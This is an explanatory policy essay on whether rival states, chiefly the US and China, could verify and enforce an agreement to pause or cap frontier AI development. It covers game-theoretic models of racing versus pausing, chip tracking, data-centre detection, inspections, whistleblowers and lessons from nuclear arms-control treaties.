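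A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison at the end of 2019. The punishment may have deterred others, but it came more than a year after the twins were born, and nobody could undo the edits to their genes.

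## How rival states could check and enforce shared rules

If two governments agreed to limit AI research, each would still wonder whether the other was complying. Asked about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which quotes him, is one of many recent papers on ways to check how a rival country uses its chips. Such checks can settle Vance's doubt only if both countries would rather pause together than race.

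### When a state would rather pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) sets out the model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that The New Indian Express used to criticise Amodei. In the model, two states each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A state that pauses goes slowly enough to be safe, and may still reach superintelligence first. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers.

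The result depends on four quantities.

- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where a safe win is worth as much to the loser as to the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control falls on both states, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty is how unsure everyone is about what superintelligence requires. The more uncertainty there is, the less a lead improves a state's chance of winning.

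Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1 in the model). If both pause, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82%. The table shows what a state can expect, calculated from the model's equations.

| Cost of losing control | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
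| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Both pause or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

When the cost is below about 1.6, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game, called Trust, and each will pause if it trusts the other to. Above about 8.9, in Safe Harmony, each pauses whatever the other does. Halving the winner's advantage lowers these thresholds to about 0.3 and 3.9, so sharing the benefits of AI could encourage a pause as much as fear does.

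In the fourth situation, Subversion, one state is well ahead and pauses, while the other races to overtake it. With a gap of 0.2, which is slightly more than a state gains by skipping precautions, this happens when the cost is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

Each government acts on the cost it perceives, and the two may disagree. If one of two equally capable states puts the cost at 10 and the other puts it at 1, the first pauses and the second races. Each state also chooses only once in the model, so the model can't show what happens when one promises to pause and then cheats.

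### How long a pause could last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have paused AI research, with the follower six months behind the leader. Either could secretly resume, and the other would find out only through monitoring that both have to pay for. A country that catches the other in time can restart its own research.

In Gan's main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, before subtracting the cost of monitoring. A country that secretly advances and succeeds gets 3.2, and in an open race each gets 1.0. If cheating is detected in time with probability *q*, a country that cheats can expect 1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*), which is no better than 2.5 when *q* is at least 32%. So monitoring can deter cheating even if it misses most attempts. But at a 32% detection rate, a government that cheats anyway, perhaps because it misjudges the odds,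 would succeed 68% of the time.

For the leader, detecting cheating in time means detecting it before the follower catches up. A follower that began cheating at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, twice its lag, because much of its progress comes from learning what the leader has done, and it has less and less left to learn once the leader stops. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later can run faster. The follower could catch up in 8.6 months after a year of pausing, and in 5.7 months after two years. Detection within ten months would therefore be fast enough at first but too slow a year later.

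The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring the countries need. Eventually it costs more than they gain from the agreement.

| Version of the example | Last month in which both countries would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting research takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
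| Follower does as much safety research as the leader, and both verify it | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |

These dates come from invented payoffs and aren't forecasts, so the direction of the effects is more useful. Hidden capabilities also make joint pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms. Gan's result suggests that a pause would last longer if it stopped countries from adding chips, because growing computing power shortens the time to respond.

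In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause always becomes more attractive as the harm from losing control grows. But in Gan's model, a leader that thinks a race would almost certainly end in catastrophe won't restart its research after catching a cheat, so the threat of restarting doesn't deter cheating. The threat works only if both sides think a race would be bad but survivable. When Gan uses the very high risks from his own takeoff scenario, the threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement becomes too expensive to monitor after 10.4 months.

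### What each method can detect

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say inspectors must confirm that a country uses its declared chips as it claims and that it has no large collection of undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of checks, but that a cheating state could probably evade the technical ones until research makes substantial progress.

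| Method | What it can detect | Readiness in 2025–2026 | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Chips that never reach a declared data centre | Feasible for new chips, incomplete for old ones | How much computing power a country has, and where |
| Satellites and power records | Large undeclared data centres | Usable now, but weak against small or disguised sites | Little from satellites; industrial activity from power records |
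| Cameras and meters at declared sites | Chips going in or out; unusual activity | Gates and cameras possible within two years | The site's layout and how busy it is |
| Inspectors | Tampering, or chips running when they should be off | Routine at nuclear plants, new for data centres | Potentially equipment designs and trade secrets |
| Checks on declared workloads | Forbidden training that a lab passes off as something else | Mostly research | Potentially code, data and model weights |
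| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects of any size | Ready to set up | Whatever the person knows and tells |

### Counting chips and finding data centres

In chip accounting, inspectors record each advanced chip at the factory, follow it through packaging and testing, register the data centre that installs it, and later check that it's still there. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that this is feasible because the supply chain is concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

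Part of the later check could happen remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres from the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as highly effective and not invasive, though export enforcement doesn't use it yet.

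Chips already in circulation are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Fewer chips have been traced to a location. Epoch had matched only 15% of the chips to particular buildings, although it looked only for very large buildings.

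Satellites can find a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power) draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit into a shipping container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Power records can't single out small sites either, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity as 100 H100s.

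A data centre that a government deliberately hid could be harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors couldn't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

How much a secret cluster matters depends on the limit it could break. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 H100s, each managing 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second. Proposed international agreements would cap training at anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 calculations. The cluster would pass the lowest cap in about three days and the highest in about eight years. A strict limit is much harder to verify than a loose one, and verification gets harder as better methods let labs do more with fewer chips.

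Chip accounting could stop a government from secretly training a model with as much computing power as the largest commercial data centres have, but it can't guarantee safety.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

The simplest check at a declared data centre is to watch the gates so that nobody removes chips or brings in extra ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this as highly feasible in under two years and notes that the START nuclear treaty had similar monitoring. Inspectors would probably install their own cameras inside, pointed at the chips rather than at staff or screens.

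Cameras don't show what a chip is calculating. The proposed way to find out has four steps.

1. The lab declares what each group of chips did, and stores records from which someone could repeat the work. For training, these include the code, the data and copies of the model at intervals.
2. Inspectors choose a few stretches of work at random and run them again on computers that both sides trust.
3. They compare the results with the lab's records.
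4. They add up all the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done.

Inspectors don't have to repeat much of the work. If a lab falsified 1% of the stretches and a rerun always exposed a false one, inspectors would have a 95% chance of catching the lab with 300 random reruns. The last step, accounting for all the chip time, is harder. Over 30 days, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. If a lab declares 70 million, the missing 2 million could run almost 2,800 chips all month. Those chips might have been idle or secretly training a model, and inspectors couldn't tell which from a power meter with a 5% error.

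More precise measurements might help. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports on the electric current of an Nvidia H200 chip, including while training was hidden inside the ordinary work of answering users. The measurements were made on a laboratory bench in November 2026, in very different conditions from a data centre full of chips whose owner wants to deceive inspectors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes recording the data that flows through a cluster instead. The recordings would be raw evidence of what the chips did, but somebody would still have to check them against the rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) assesses 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones treaties need most, such as meters built into chips and proof of how a lab trained a model, are still in research and development.

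These checks could also reveal what labs most want to keep secret. A rival that could rerun training would have the code, the data and the model. In the design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a secure processor examines records of the work and reports to the verifier only whether a claim about that work is true. Both governments would have to trust that processor, and American and Chinese officials would each worry about a hidden flaw in a device from the other country. Baker and colleagues suggest small computer clusters that both sides can inspect and guard.

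Even a list of data centres has military value, since a rival could use it to choose targets. Gan cites research by Coe and Vaynman that argues arms control is rare because the openness that would reassure a rival can also make a country less secure. His model includes only the financial cost of monitoring, so a real agreement could be harder to reach than his dates suggest.

### Inspectors and whistleblowers

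Inspectors could partly make up for immature verification technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes continuous checks at declared sites, including by inspectors, and cites the two resident inspectors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assigns to American reactors. If inspectors couldn't be confident about what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. A power meter can confirm that a chip is off, so this rule would work even if more sophisticated methods failed. Switching chips off would be extremely expensive, though, because the same chips also serve customers.

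Inspectors can also visit undeclared sites if they have the right to enter. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member can't refuse. But Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no member has ever used this right. A government may hesitate to accuse a rival when it could be wrong.

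Whistleblowers can expose projects that satellites would not find. Scher suggests anonymous channels, large rewards and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the resulting penalties, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowers can report only the violation, without revealing a lab's other secrets.

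The chance that somebody reports a secret project depends on how many people know about it. If each of 200 staff had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be an 87% chance of at least one report. With 20 staff, the chance would be only 18%. A government would also choose staff for loyalty, which would lower the chance further. Automated research makes reports even less likely, because AI systems could do work that would once have required hundreds of potential whistleblowers.

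Scher is most pessimistic about checking research that needs little computing power. About half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that used fewer than eight H100 chips. Testing whether a method works at scale takes far more chips, so such tests are easier to detect. Scher guesses that a ban could cut research on frontier capabilities to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, mostly because people and investors avoid illegal work. This guess depends on governments enforcing the ban at home.

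### What earlier treaties counted

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. It allowed underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted more inspections on Soviet soil than the Soviet Union would accept, so the two governments left underground tests out of the ban.

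The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it didn't end the arms race. Both countries went on to carry out most of their nuclear tests underground. France and China never joined, and both tested weapons in the atmosphere after 1963.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced their first agreements in 1972. One froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, because each country could use satellites to count the other's silos and watch its submarines being built. Neither could use satellites to count the warheads inside a missile, and both put more warheads on each missile. The agreements also banned each side from interfering with the other's satellites and other means of checking from a distance, a provision that Scher traces through later treaties up to New START.

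In AI research, a government can count chips, large data centres and megawatts, and with inspectors it can also count chips that are switched off. It can't count new ideas, or measure from outside how capable an AI system is or how fast it is improving itself. It would need a lab's internal records even to check that the lab had kept to a waiting period.

Agreements that require smaller sacrifices can be harder to verify. Inspectors could check fairly well that labs were obeying a full pause with the chips switched off, although it requires the largest sacrifice. To check a milder rule, such as a speed limit on self-improvement, they would have to understand what happens inside every frontier lab.

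The treaties also suggest how governments would get around the rules without breaking them. Under a limit on computing power, they would have reason to seek better results from the same chips, just as SALT's signatories put more warheads on the same missiles.

States can begin negotiating rules for AI before they have a way to verify compliance. For the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, experts developed a device that could distinguish types of missile by measuring neutrons, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). But those experts knew which physical signal to measure, whereas no measurement can yet reliably show that an AI system is dangerous before it does harm.

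### What to do about a violation

Evidence of cheating is useful only if the other side can respond. In Gan's model, the other side suspends its own obligations and restarts its research. Each government can do this itself, without a court or police force. But if a lab trained one model slightly above the limit, a rival that resumed all its frontier research would turn a small violation into a race. An agreement would need smaller penalties for smaller violations, such as extra inspections or a temporary cut in the number of chips a country can install.

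Members could also trade chips with each other and deny them to countries that stay out or cheat. Koopmanschap and Barten include such restrictions among the controls they consider technically sufficient for new chips. The threat is serious today because supply chains are concentrated, but it will weaken as China learns to make better chips. It also works mainly against China, which would need its own way to punish American cheating, perhaps by closing its market or withholding the rare-earth metals that chip and electronics makers use. An agreement that only one side could enforce would be hard for the other to accept.

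The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and it could relax these controls to reward verified restraint. A January 2026 rule moved Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for eligible Chinese users, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports. Washington could make future sales depend on location checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that export controls would be a useful way to test methods that a later agreement might need, although these methods only detect violations.

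Controls meant to keep America ahead are harder to combine with an agreement. Beijing could see a pause as an attempt to make its disadvantage permanent. It would also have more reason to buy smuggled chips and build its own supply chain, and either would put chips beyond the reach of foreign inspectors.

Another problem is that, in Roussel and colleagues' equations, chip controls can make the state that is behind less willing to stop racing. In the example of Subversion, that state stops when it puts the harm from losing control above 3.6. If chip controls widen its gap from 0.2 to 0.4, the threshold rises to 4.1, because a state that is almost certain to lose if it follows the rules gives up less by breaking them.

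But the same controls cut its chance of overtaking a paused leader from 38% to 8%, and the chance that its race ends in catastrophe from 5.7% to 1.1%. Gan also finds that slowing the follower's own research by a quarter gives the leader another month and a half to respond to cheating, and that halving what the follower learns from the leader adds almost three months. So chip controls can make an agreement harder to reach but easier to keep, and reduce the danger if there is none. Amodei's policy of seeking both chip controls and an agreement is coherent, though The New Indian Express suggests otherwise, but the United States would probably have to offer China some chips or shared benefits to get it to sign.

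### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The U.S. and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported that month. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune. By November, Bessent was also describing an expected exchange of methods for testing models. None of these measures limits what a lab may train or lets one country inspect the other.

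Trump has rejected a slowdown. The New Indian Express reports that Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's September essay. His slogan, "Whoever wins AI, wins", amounts to assuming that the winner's advantage in Roussel and colleagues' model is close to 1, the value least favourable to a pause. He again opposed global regulation at the November summit in Shenzhen.

China's position sounds more favourable to an agreement. Xi used the same summit to urge the two countries to coordinate on safety, and a July conference in Shanghai recorded an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization there. But coordination on safety can mean anything from sharing incident reports to stopping research. China's generative AI rules cover services offered to the public but not research or internal use, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, so they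 wouldn't slow a lab that was using AI to build its successor. China also promotes open-weight models, which would be hard to reconcile with strict limits on who can use dangerous capabilities.

Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that American policy could provoke the race it is meant to win. Alibaba's announcement counts against their view. Its chief executive has set out a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The plan is the company's and not the Chinese government's, but the government could have objected to it.

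Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence is Western and predates Trump's second term. The Hugging Face breach and the new incident channel are better signs that officials take the danger seriously, but they don't show that either president thinks losing control would be harmful enough to justify accepting a pause.

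### Whether an agreement is possible or wise

The strongest argument against an agreement is that compliance would be hard to check and winning would be valuable. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, compares AI with earlier arms control on eight dimensions, including verification, military and economic value and the cost of entry, and concludes that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons were. His main test case is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands despite international talks on weapons. This is weak evidence about Washington and Beijing, because countries already at war have much less reason to hold back than countries trying to avoid a shared disaster. His argument about verification is stronger, but he overstates it by calling verification impossible, since chips and large data centres can be at least partly counted.

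An agreement could also be dangerous if one side kept it and the other didn't. In Gan's scenario, capping monthly risk in the leading country lowers the probability that its own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65% when the follower is left out of the calculation. If the follower keeps racing, the same cap raises the global probability from 80% to 97%, because the follower catches up at the stage when both countries' systems are most dangerous. Baker and colleagues warn that intrusive monitoring could also concentrate power in whoever runs it. They recommend limiting monitoring to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

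Those who favour an agreement point out that an AI system beyond human control would threaten both countries, whoever built it. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other at least as much as these two countries do, and still made agreements they could verify. A government that refuses to negotiate also accepts the dangers of racing, which Rendall and colleagues list as being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of AI.

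In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause by both countries lowers the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, and the same pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29%. The advantage of an agreement is a longer pause. A leader pausing alone would lose its lead after 12 months, but together the countries could pause for 24 months, which lowers the probability to 7%. All these figures assume that whichever country finishes first also ends the danger from the other. If it doesn't, the probability is 79% even with the 24-month pause, because the danger from the follower continues until it has finished too. Both countries would have to use the pause to agree on what happens when it ends.

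On this evidence, a verified limit on very large training runs looks technically possible within a few years if governments pay for the remaining research, but a reliable ban on small experiments does not. Neither is politically close to happening. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends starting with measures that don't require anyone to slow down, such as tracking chips and exchanging the locations of major data centres. If a serious incident persuaded both presidents to pause next month, they would have satellites, spies and informants to check on each other, but no complete register of chips and no proven way to tell what those chips were being used for.
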